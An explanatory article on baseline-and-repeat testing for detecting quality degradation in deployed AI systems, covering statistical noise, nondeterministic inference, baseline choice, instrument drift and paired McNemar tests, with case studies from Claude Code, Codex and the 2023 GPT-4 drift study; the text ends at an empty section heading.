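# Baseline-and-repeat testing: detecting degradation in AI systems with cheap recurring probes

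## What a baseline-and-repeat test is

Baseline-and-repeat testing is a way to detect whether an AI system has become worse. A tester asks the system a small, fixed set of questions while it is working well, records the answers, and asks the same questions again on a schedule. The company that runs the system can do this, and so can a customer who reaches it only through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers.

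A tester gives an AI system 100 questions, each with one right answer. The system gets 80 right in the week when the tester accepts it as healthy. A month later, the system under the same name gets 74 right. The drop may be an early sign of a fault that users are about to notice, or it may be luck, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The two scores alone are poor evidence for either explanation.

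The system is everything between an input and the output: the model, its settings, the servers it runs on, any standing instructions, and the harness. The harness is the software around the model that sends the inputs, supplies tools and settings and, in a test, grades the answers. A probe is one fixed input with a rule for reading the output. The 100 questions with their answer key are 100 probes, which together make up a panel. The healthy baseline is the system's recorded behaviour in a state the tester has accepted as good, here the score of 80 and the 100 answers behind it. A repeat is any later run of the same panel under the same conditions. Drift is any lasting change from the baseline, good, bad or neutral, and degradation is drift that makes the system worse at something its users need.

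The tester also has to specify which system is being tested, because a product can get worse while the API that serves the same models does not. In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, worse for some of its users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected. A panel sent through the API in those weeks would have correctly shown no degradation there, but it would have missed the problems in Claude Code.

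### What can change under a fixed name

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that providers update their models without changing the names. Other parts of a system can also change and make it worse without notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks before the company traced them.

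A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. Whatever shifts those probabilities, or alters the text that the model has in front of it, or interferes with the picking, can change the answer. The main candidates are these:

- Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Every token probability comes out of them, so extra training on one subject can alter answers on another. A provider can also swap the whole model. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, reports that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different one with 14 billion, with a public announcement but under the old name.
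- Quantization, the practice of storing numbers such as the weights at lower precision (4 bits each instead of 16, say) to make the model cheaper to run. The rounding nudges the probabilities, and where two tokens were almost level the other one may now win.
- Serving software and hardware. Different chips and different versions of the code round the same sums differently, and bugs can do worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, the report of an OpenAI team on complaints about its coding agent Codex, describes slightly poorer results on some older hardware and a bug in the token-picking code that made answers switch language in mid-sentence. The bug touched fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
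- Routing, the assignment of each request to one of many servers. A single name can cover several configurations, so some users may get a worse system while others notice nothing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, raise the possibility that some providers switch to lighter models at peak hours, though they offer it as a possibility and not as a finding.
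- The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of the user's words. The model reads them as part of every input. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more detail. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from it.
- Reasoning effort, the setting for how much working a model writes out before it answers. More working generally gives better output and a longer wait. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the decision on 7 April, after users complained.
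- The harness, which controls what the model gets to see. From 26 March to 10 April a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour. The model carried on with less and less record of why it had started what it was doing, and users reported forgetfulness and repetition.

The last three of these overlapped in time, on different portions of traffic. According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad and inconsistent degradation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce it at first.

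### Benchmarks, live traffic and fingerprints

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories. Baseline-and-repeat testing belongs to the one they call functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. They argue that tests done before release need to be repeated afterwards, partly because controlled tests leave out the conditions of real use and partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Baseline-and-repeat testing is easy to confuse with several related practices.

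A benchmark is a set of questions for ranking systems, usually run once on each to get an absolute score and compare it with other systems' scores. A baseline-and-repeat test compares a system only with its own past results, so a score of 80 is neither good nor bad in itself. A panel that can't separate two leading models may still work well, provided that the healthy system and a broken version of it get different results.

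Monitoring live traffic means tracking signs of real use, such as complaint rates, thumbs-down clicks and how many users come back. It covers what people do with the system, which no small panel can, but the users' questions change too. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, separates data drift, in which the mix of inputs shifts, from concept drift, in which the desired output for a given input shifts. The Codex investigation found a similar change in use. Sessions had stayed roughly the same length over several weeks, but users' setups had become more complex, with more external tools attached. If complaints rise in such a period, the product may have declined, or people may be asking more of it. A fixed panel eliminates data drift because its questions stay the same. Concept drift can still make its answer key wrong, which is a good reason to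 leave out questions whose right answer depends on the date.

Fingerprinting tries to identify the model behind an interface. As Chauvin and colleagues note, its techniques overlap with change detection and one can often serve for the other, but some fingerprinting methods are designed to ignore the small changes in a model that a drift test has to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) defines a related task, auditing, as checking whether a deployed model is as claimed. One of the paper's test cases is a provider that answers a growing share of requests with a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it instead of the original. A baseline-and-repeat test would catch that switch only if it happened after the baseline, because a provider that had served the 4-bit version from the first day would pass every repeat.

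### How much 74 out of 100 can tell

Any score from a limited number of answers has sampling error, which is the difference between that score and the average over endless repetitions. The standard error is the usual measure of its size. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For the healthy run, that is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. A system whose true average is 80 will therefore score between about 72 and 88 on about 95% of its runs, a range that includes 74.

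That still overstates the test's precision, because the baseline of 80 came from a single run and has its own error. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A fall of six points is barely larger than one standard error.

The formal version starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute. Here it is that the system has not changed. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one that turned up. For 80 against 74 it comes to about 0.3: an unchanged system would show a gap of six points or more, up or down, in roughly three out of ten such pairs of runs. (This is not a 30% chance that the system is unchanged. That would depend also on how often such systems change, and the p-value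 contains no information about that.)

A tester who wants a yes-or-no answer has to set a threshold in advance, and the common choice is to report a change when p is below 0.05. With this threshold, about one in twenty tests of an unchanged system will give a false alarm, a report of a change when none has happened. The two scores have to differ by more than 11 points to meet the threshold, so the test would report a decline only if the second run scored 68 or lower.

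So 74 does not show that the system has got worse, but it does not show that the system is fine either, which people tend to forget. Kaplan asks of any study that reports no change how large a change it could have missed. The answer depends on power, the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size. If the system has lost six points, a test on 100 questions at the 5% threshold will detect the loss a little less than one time in five. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest decline that a test will detect with a stated power at a stated false-alarm rate. For 80% power and 5% false alarms, it is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which in the opening case is 16 points, a fall from 80 to 64. To detect a six-point fall with the same power and false-alarm rate, the tester would need about 700 questions.

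Asking more questions reduces the minimum detectable effect, and so does asking each question several times and averaging the results. In a worked example from Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in a score into prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different occasions, and data noise, which arises because the test contains only some of the questions that would have served equally well. Miller's formula covers both. A repeat test uses the same questions each time, so if the tester only wants to know whether the system has changed on this panel, only prediction noise matters. In that case, 4 points is an upper limit, assuming that the answers within a run do not influence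 one another.

The actual standard error depends on how consistently the healthy system answers each question. If every question has an 80% chance of a right answer, the standard error is the full 4 points. If the system always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, the standard error is zero, and a score of 74 proves that something has changed. Real panels fall somewhere in between, and the totals don't show where, so the tester has to know how often the healthy system gets the same question right on one run and wrong on another.

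### Changed, worse, or why

An evaluator may run a baseline-and-repeat test to find out whether the system has changed, whether it has got worse, or what caused the difference. These questions require different probes.

To learn whether the system has changed, the tester can use any input, because every reproducible difference counts and the probe needs no right answer. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked model APIs hourly on this principle, take as their null hypothesis that the outputs at two moments come from the same distribution. They say that rejecting it does not reveal what kind of change took place. It also does not reveal whether anyone is worse off. The Codex team compared the raw tokens that reached its model over several months and found that two extra newline characters had been added to each request around the description of the tools. A sufficiently sensitive test of change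 could have detected them, though Tibo reports that they had no effect on performance.

To test whether the system has got worse, the tester needs probes that can be marked right or wrong and that resemble the work users bring. Wang's data noise also matters here. Six more failures on a fixed panel of 100 questions, even if they are certainly real, are evidence about those questions, and a claim that the system is now worse at programming or arithmetic in general has to allow for the other questions the tester might have picked. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts a false positive when the detector reports a change and there was none. For a tester concerned with quality, an alarm over a real but harmless change is also a false positive.

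Finding the cause requires comparisons that change one part of the system and keep the rest fixed. Anthropic's engineers removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations than before, and found that one instruction caused the 3% drop. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no regression from that instruction. At OpenAI, the Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, on every version of its command-line tool from 0.40 onward, and on two months of prompt changes. It ruled out the prompts and the web-search option as causes and took the weaker hardware out of service. After a week in which some of its engineers worked on nothing else, the team had found a few small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline.

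## The healthy baseline and its noise

A baseline records how a system behaved when the tester ran the panel, but it does not show that the system was healthy. If the system already had a fault, the baseline includes it. Later runs with the same fault then match the baseline, and the test reports a change only when an engineer fixes the fault.

Error rates, response times and availability checks do not establish that a system is healthy, because they register only whether a response came back. A system can pass all three while its answers are systematically wrong, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out. Of the public incidents verified for that study, 53% were silent in this sense. Steady behaviour is not proof of health either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models lost accuracy within the first 20 turns of a dialogue although the tasks got no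 harder, and their replies became more alike as they failed. A tester who started recording after turn 20 would have taken the baseline from a system that was coherent and consistent but already degraded.

### Where a baseline can come from

A certified reference is a baseline that someone has checked independently of the monitoring. It can be known weights that the tester runs, or outputs that the tester stored after a full evaluation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compared compressed versions of Llama models with the official 16-bit release running on eight GPUs of one type. Only a certified reference can expose a fault that was there from the first day, such as the covert swap for a cheaper model that Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) worry about.

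Its main weakness is that customers of a closed model cannot get the weights. It also establishes only what somebody has checked. When Kübler's team ran a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The same 4-bit weights lost much less in a spot check with different serving software, which suggests a bug in the first serving software. Knowing the weights is therefore not enough to know how the whole system will perform. Stored outputs likewise depend on the evaluation behind them. The word limit that later lowered Claude Code's score by 3% on one evaluation had passed several weeks of testing.

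A launch-period window uses the average of the runs from the first days or weeks after a release as the baseline. Anyone with API access can collect these runs, but only during that period. This baseline matches what users usually mean when they complain that a model used to be better. However, it assumes that the system was healthy at launch, when the provider may still be fixing the serving software and traffic may be unusual.

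A rolling window compares the latest runs with those shortly before them. It needs no record of the launch and adapts automatically to every update. It catches a sudden drop only while the older, better runs remain in the window. Once they leave, the degraded state becomes the baseline. On 8 November 2026, the public tracker behind AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* showed no model below its "recent baseline". It could have missed an older decline, depending on how far back "recent" goes.

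### A loss of 0.1 points a day

Suppose a system loses 0.1 points a day and the tester compares each week's average with the previous week's. The gap stays at 0.7 points because both averages fall together. If the tester runs the panel once a day and single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. A test at the 5% significance level would flag the decline in about 7% of comparisons, compared with 5% for an unchanged system. After 100 days the system has lost 10 points, but the tester has seen alarms at little more than the normal false alarm rate.

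With a fixed baseline, the loss accumulates. A week 45 days after the baseline week is 4.5 points lower, a drop the test has about an 80% chance of detecting. At 100 days the gap is 10 points, or more than six standard errors.

Legitimate updates can make a fixed baseline misleading. If a provider improves the model and the score rises from 80 to 85, a later fault can erase all five points before the test shows any loss against the old baseline. If an update lowers the score slightly but users are happy with the trade, the test keeps reporting a decline that nobody wants to reverse. The tester can record a new baseline after each update, but the system has no valid comparison until that is done, and the new baseline includes any fault the update introduced. Frequent resets also make slow declines hard to detect again, because a tester who resets every 30 days never sees more than 3 points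 of the loss at once.

It seems best to use both a rolling window to catch sudden drops and a fixed baseline to catch slow ones, and to keep the old fixed baseline on file after a reset. If the provider leaves the previous version available for a while, the tester can run both versions in the same week and measure the difference. The tester can also set a tolerance to avoid reacting to small, harmless differences. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), the operator intervenes only if quality differs from the baseline by more than a preset amount Δ. The tolerance should apply to the total distance from the original baseline, because a tolerance that starts again at every reset allows an unlimited decline in small steps.

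### Why an unchanged model answers differently

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so one would expect the same answer every time.

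In practice the answers still differ, because computers round. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1230 if the computer works from left to right, since 1234 rounds back to 1230 at each step. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model performs a vast number of such sums for each token, and changing the order of addition shifts the probabilities slightly.

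In 2025, Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab, traced the changing order mainly to server load. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Horace He argues that the standard operations for producing text do not depend on which parallel processor finishes first, contrary to a common explanation for the changing order. The same multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times, gave results identical to the last bit.

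He then asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to tell him about Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he used rewritten routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. He counted different answers, not errors, so the experiment does not show how much a score would change. The rewritten routines are also slower. In one test, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two deterministic versions took 42.

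An operator could use such routines for its probes and get a noise floor close to zero. But if its customers' requests still go through the standard software, the probes no longer test what the customers get. The routines' results also still depend on the type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver and library versions as sources of variation. A customer whose requests go to a mixed fleet of servers will get variation from all three sources.

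Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how this affects scores. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. They ran each model in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Every run of a model used the same weights, the same questions and greedy decoding.

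In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. This is the "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract, but the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been wider. The percentage of heads in 30 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so greedy decoding was no more stable than chance on this small test. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24.

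Length explains much of the difference. Once two runs choose different tokens, each continues from its own text, and a reasoning model may still have thousands of tokens to write. On MATH500, nearly all of this model's answers diverged between at least two of the 12 configurations, after about 65 tokens on average. 32-bit arithmetic eliminated the model's variation on AIME'24, but it doubles memory use and running time.

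A customer can reduce this noise by averaging. When Yuan's team used a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 answers, it was 0.4. An average over many random answers is therefore a safer baseline than one greedy run, whose variation is visible only if the run is repeated. The team did not test models above 70 billion parameters or a wide range of chips, so its figures may not hold for a large commercial system.

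### Rerun controls

Testers have to measure the noise floor of the system they are testing. They can do this with a rerun control, which compares the unchanged system with itself. Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice to test an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 25,000 questions. The two scores differed by 0.02 points, although 1.31% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. When they switched to different serving software, a different number of GPUs or an older type of GPU, 2.4% to 2.8% of the answers flipped, and the score changed by up to 0.14 points.

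Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, are far noisier. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A noise floor measured on one panel therefore doesn't apply to another, and a two-point fall that would be overwhelming evidence of degradation on Kübler's 25,000 questions would be almost no evidence on a single run of agents.

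The reruns also have to vary in the ways that later repeats will vary. Runs in the same hour may share the same servers and load. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs in the same hour, and that the average level shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of nine runs in one hour then has a standard error of √(1² + 3²/9), or 1.4 points. The average of nine runs on nine different days has a standard error of √((1² + 3²)/9), or 1.05 points. A tester who ran all nine in one hour would have the less precise baseline but would think it was more precise, because the standard error estimated from those scores would leave out the variation between days and come to about 1.0.

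The same reruns can check the false-alarm rate. The tester treats some of them as a baseline and others as a repeat, applies the planned test, and counts how often it detects a change. At a 5% threshold, about one comparison in twenty should show a change. If far more do, the threshold is based on too low an estimate of the noise. An operator can confirm from its own records that the system stayed the same during the reruns, but a customer has to assume it. If the provider changed the system halfway through, the effect of that change will be counted as noise, making the later test less sensitive.

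### What a short baseline costs

Let σ be the standard deviation of single-run scores in the rerun control. If the runs are independent, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between the baseline average and the repeat average is

σ²/n_baseline + σ²/n_repeat,

where each n is a number of runs. More repeats shrink only the right-hand term, so the standard error can never fall below σ/√n_baseline. This σ contains only prediction noise, because the questions stay the same.

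With σ = 3 points, 80% power and 5% false alarms, the minimum detectable effects are:

| Runs in the baseline | 1 run in the repeat | 7 runs in the repeat | Unlimited runs in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 points | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 7 | 9.0 points | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 28 | 8.5 points | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

If a tester saved only one run while the system was healthy, no amount of later testing will reliably detect a five-point loss. The healthy system may no longer be available to rerun by the time anyone notices the problem.

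Every later comparison also contains the same baseline error. If the baseline is 3 points too high, ten later weekly scores will all tend to fall 3 points below it even if the system hasn't changed. Because those ten results share one error, they are not independent evidence of a decline. The baseline should therefore have more runs than any one repeat. For a fixed total number of runs and k repeats of equal size, the variance of each comparison is smallest when the baseline has √k times as many runs as each repeat. With 25 weekly repeats planned, that means five times as many. Collection shouldn't go on too long, though, because the system may well change during a baseline that takes two months.

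Chance does more harm when the tester chooses the baseline by its result. Scores that are extreme partly through luck tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect known as regression to the mean. Suppose a system stays the same for 20 weeks, with one run a day and σ = 3, and the tester uses the best week as the healthy baseline. Weekly averages have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the best of 20 will be about 2.1 points above the true level on average. The next week will probably look about two points worse even though the system hasn't changed. At the 5% threshold, roughly one ordinary week in five would give a false alarm of decline, instead of the expected one in forty.

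A team can set its baseline too high by accident if it compares several candidate versions on the panel, releases the one with the highest score and stores that score as the baseline. The winning score probably reflects some luck as well as merit, so the team should run the chosen version again and take the baseline only from the new runs. A tester who starts monitoring after a bad week has the opposite problem, because a baseline that is too low hides real losses. Choosing the baseline dates before seeing any scores avoids both problems.

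### Drift of the instrument

The score also depends on the tester's own setup, which includes the machines where agents run their code, the time limits, and the program that reads the answers. A change in any of these can move the score even if the system under test hasn't changed.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) measured one such effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out in a small isolated computer called a container. Anthropic's engineers kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the containers' resources. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous of six settings than under the strictest. The strictest setting shut down any container that exceeded its specified resources even briefly, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% when containers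 had no resource limits.

The errors explain only part of the gap. As resources rose to three times the specified amount, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With even more resources, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The agents had begun to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, which made the same tasks easier. A repeat on larger machines could therefore hide a real decline of several points.

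Heavy load can also slow the service so much that an agent runs out of time on a task it could have finished. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times did, but they did not measure this formally. The tester should record timeouts and crashes separately from wrong answers, since excluding them changes which tasks are in the panel and counting them as failures lowers the score. For example, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A system that solves 80% of 477 problems scores 76% if the missing 23 count as failures. Timeouts should also have their own baseline, because users may care if the service becomes too slow to finish its work.

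Grading can fail without any visible error. On one set of mathematics problems, Kübler's healthy 70-billion-parameter Llama scored close to zero because the grading program could not read its answers properly, and the team left the set out. That score would have been useless as a baseline because it could hardly have fallen if the model had degraded. When a second language model does the grading, it can change while keeping the same name, just as the model being tested can. The tester can check for this by keeping the baseline answers and having the current grader mark them again. Because the answers are the same, any lasting change in their scores comes from the grader.

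The tester can prevent some of this trouble by pinning the exact versions of the harness, container, grader and panel, along with the time limits and resources, and recording them with every run. When one of them has to change, the tester runs the old and new versions side by side or starts a new baseline. AI Stupid Level, for instance, activates its detectors only after ten days of results on the current version of its tests. Pinning a dated version of the target model also helps, but the provider can still change the servers that run it.

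To correct for changes that pinning misses, the tester can also run a control model, an open-weight model whose weights and serving software stay frozen on the tester's own machines. Both models take the same panel with the same harness and grader. The corrected change is the target's change minus the control's. If the target falls from 80 to 74 and the control from 71 to 67, four of the target's six lost points probably come from the instrument and two from the target itself.

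The subtraction adds noise because the control's two averages also have errors. With σ = 3 for both models and seven runs in each average, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points and the minimum detectable effect from 4.5 to about 6.3. Extra runs of the control, which are cheap on a small model, remove some of this added noise. The method also assumes that the instrument affects both models equally. A shorter time limit hurts a slow reasoning model more than a fast one, and network congestion between the tester and the provider doesn't affect a control that runs on the tester's own machines.

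Without a frozen control, score changes in other models on the same task can hint at whether the model or the task changed. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* describes scores from the second half of October 2026. On a task called catalyst and scenario analysis, several models from different developers fell by the same 0.07 points, and on identifying the language of a text, every model with a reported change scored lower. Separate faults would be unlikely to produce the same drop, so a change in the task or its grading is more likely, but Fronset had not found the cause. The evidence is Fronset's own, and the company sells a service that chooses models using these scores. One model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash, fell on every task measured, and by 0.13 on the task where others fell by 0.07. That leaves 0.06 points for the model itself, but without a figure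 for the variation between runs, nobody can tell whether that is more than noise.

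## Telling a worse system from a different one

The noise floor is how far a score can move by chance. A larger movement shows that something has changed, but a system can give different answers without becoming less able or less useful. This difficulty arose in the best-known study of a declining AI system.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked both versions whether given numbers were prime and told them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The first version of the paper had reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4% on an earlier set of 500 questions.

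### Five hundred prime numbers

All 500 numbers in that earlier set were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. Neither version did the divisions needed to check. In a typical March answer, the model listed every possible divisor and then said, without dividing, that none worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that only the default guess had changed, not the ability. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the earlier set had instead risen from 7.4% to 86.8%, and they explained that apparent improvement in the same way.

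Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the 84% and 51% figures come from this larger set. The objection therefore applies to the paper's first version but not, at least in the same form, to the revised one. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, which is close to GPT-4's June score of 51%.

The March score of 84% is still weak evidence of mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2 or 5, which is obvious from the last digit. A system that called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or about 84% overall. Chen and colleagues report that the March version recognised numbers divisible by 2 or 5, though the matching score doesn't prove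 that GPT-4 worked this way. Narayanan and Kapoor found no ability in either version, which is compatible with the March score because they had left out every number with a factor below 30 and so removed this shortcut.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular one. In a talk in October 2023, after the revision, they still saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, only that its behaviour had changed and that it needed slightly different prompts. They accept that changed behaviour can be as bad as lost capability for a user whose prompts stop working.

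Another task in the paper shows the loss of behaviour more clearly. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Always giving the same answer could not have produced the March score, because the right answers ranged from 0 to 4. In June the model mostly answered 1, which was right for about a third of the questions. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June, so the instruction added 57 points in March but only 3 in June. The June answers given with the instruction averaged ten characters. The model had stopped writing out its working, so a customer who relied on that prompt had a worse system, even if the model could still do the task with a different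 prompt.

A baseline-and-repeat test measures behaviour on fixed prompts, so a change in the system's default answer can look like a decline. To distinguish the two, the panel needs roughly equal numbers of items with opposite correct answers, and the tester should score each group separately. If accuracy falls on the "yes" items and rises on the "no" items, the system has probably shifted its default towards "no". If accuracy falls on both, the system has become worse at telling them apart. On multiple-choice questions, the tester can spread the correct answers evenly over the letters.

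The same applies to refusals. Chen and colleagues also put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4, which the model was not supposed to answer directly. It answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. The drop could mean that GPT-4 had become better at recognising dangerous questions or just more reluctant to answer. A system that refused every request would score perfectly on this set, so the panel would also need harmless requests to show which had happened.

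### One set of answers, two scores

Whether a system seems to have got worse can also depend on how its answers are graded. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and sent its whole reply to an automatic judge. In March 52% of the replies passed, and in June 10%. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which kept the replies from running unedited. When the researchers removed the extra text, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%. The June version was therefore worse for a customer whose software ran the replies directly, but better for a programmer who copied the code out of a chat window.

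Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, also found that the grading method can greatly change a score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy was 23.2% with one rule for extracting final answers and 56.6% with another, applied to the same text. A tester who stores the raw outputs can mark them twice, once strictly and once after cleaning up the format. A fall in the strict score alone suggests a change in format, which may still matter to users, and a fall in both suggests that the answers themselves are worse.

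### Comparing question by question

Even with balanced questions and a suitable grader, the tester still has to decide whether a lower score is more than noise. The fall from 80 to 74 in the opening example was well within the sampling error of two independent scores, but the two runs used the same questions. Kübler and colleagues, a team at Amazon, compare the runs question by question, with a version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose the 100 questions came out like this:

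| | Right in the repeat | Wrong in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the baseline | 73 | 7 |
| Wrong in the baseline | 1 | 19 |

Of the 100 questions, 92 had the same result in both runs, so only the eight that flipped help show which run was better. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong (here 7), c the number that went from wrong to right (here 1), and N the total number of questions. The flip probability is the chance that a question's result changes, estimated as (b + c)/N, or 8%. The degradation probability is the chance that a flip is for the worse, estimated as b/(b + c), or 7/8. The system's accuracy has fallen if and only if the true degradation probability is above one half.

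If the system has not changed, every flip is like the toss of a fair coin. A question that the system answers correctly 90% of the time is as likely to go from right to wrong (0.9 × 0.1) as from wrong to right (0.1 × 0.9), and the same holds for any other percentage. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least seven heads in eight tosses. Of the 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences, one has eight heads and eight have seven heads, so the p-value is 9/256, or 0.035. This is below the 5% threshold, so the result counts as a decline.

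The result depends on the number of flips, which the two totals do not reveal. All the rows below describe a fall from 80 to 74:

| Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Flip rate | Share of flips for the worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6% | 100% | 0.016 |
| 7 | 1 | 8% | 88% | 0.035 |
| 8 | 2 | 10% | 80% | 0.055 |
| 16 | 10 | 26% | 62% | 0.16 |

In the last row, the system's answers vary so much that a net loss of six questions is unremarkable.

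Kübler's team uses a one-sided test, which counts only declines as evidence. When the score has fallen, the p-value is half that of a two-sided test, which would also count equally large improvements. The tester has to choose the direction before seeing the results, because always testing in whichever direction the score moved doubles the false alarm rate set by the threshold.

The test is exact because it calculates the p-value directly from coin-toss probabilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve. The choice rarely matters except near the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models differ by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. These values are so close that treating only the first as evidence of a difference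 would put too much weight on the 5% threshold.

If the tester asks each question several times, the repetitions do not count as extra questions. Suppose a system always gives the same answers and the tester runs both the baseline and the repeat test from the example ten times. The counts become 70 and 10, and the p-value drops below one in a billion, although the tester has learned nothing new. Kübler and colleagues instead average the repetitions for each question and use a permutation test. The computer randomly swaps or keeps each question's baseline and repeat averages, then recalculates the overall difference. After thousands of these shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share in which the decline is at least as large as the observed one.

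In a trial on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with 24 answers to each question, a plain rerun scored 0.47 points higher than the baseline, and the test did not flag a decline. Cutting the model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the score from 65.6% to 58.6%, with the smallest p-value that 100,000 shuffles can give.

### Altered Llama and Mistral models

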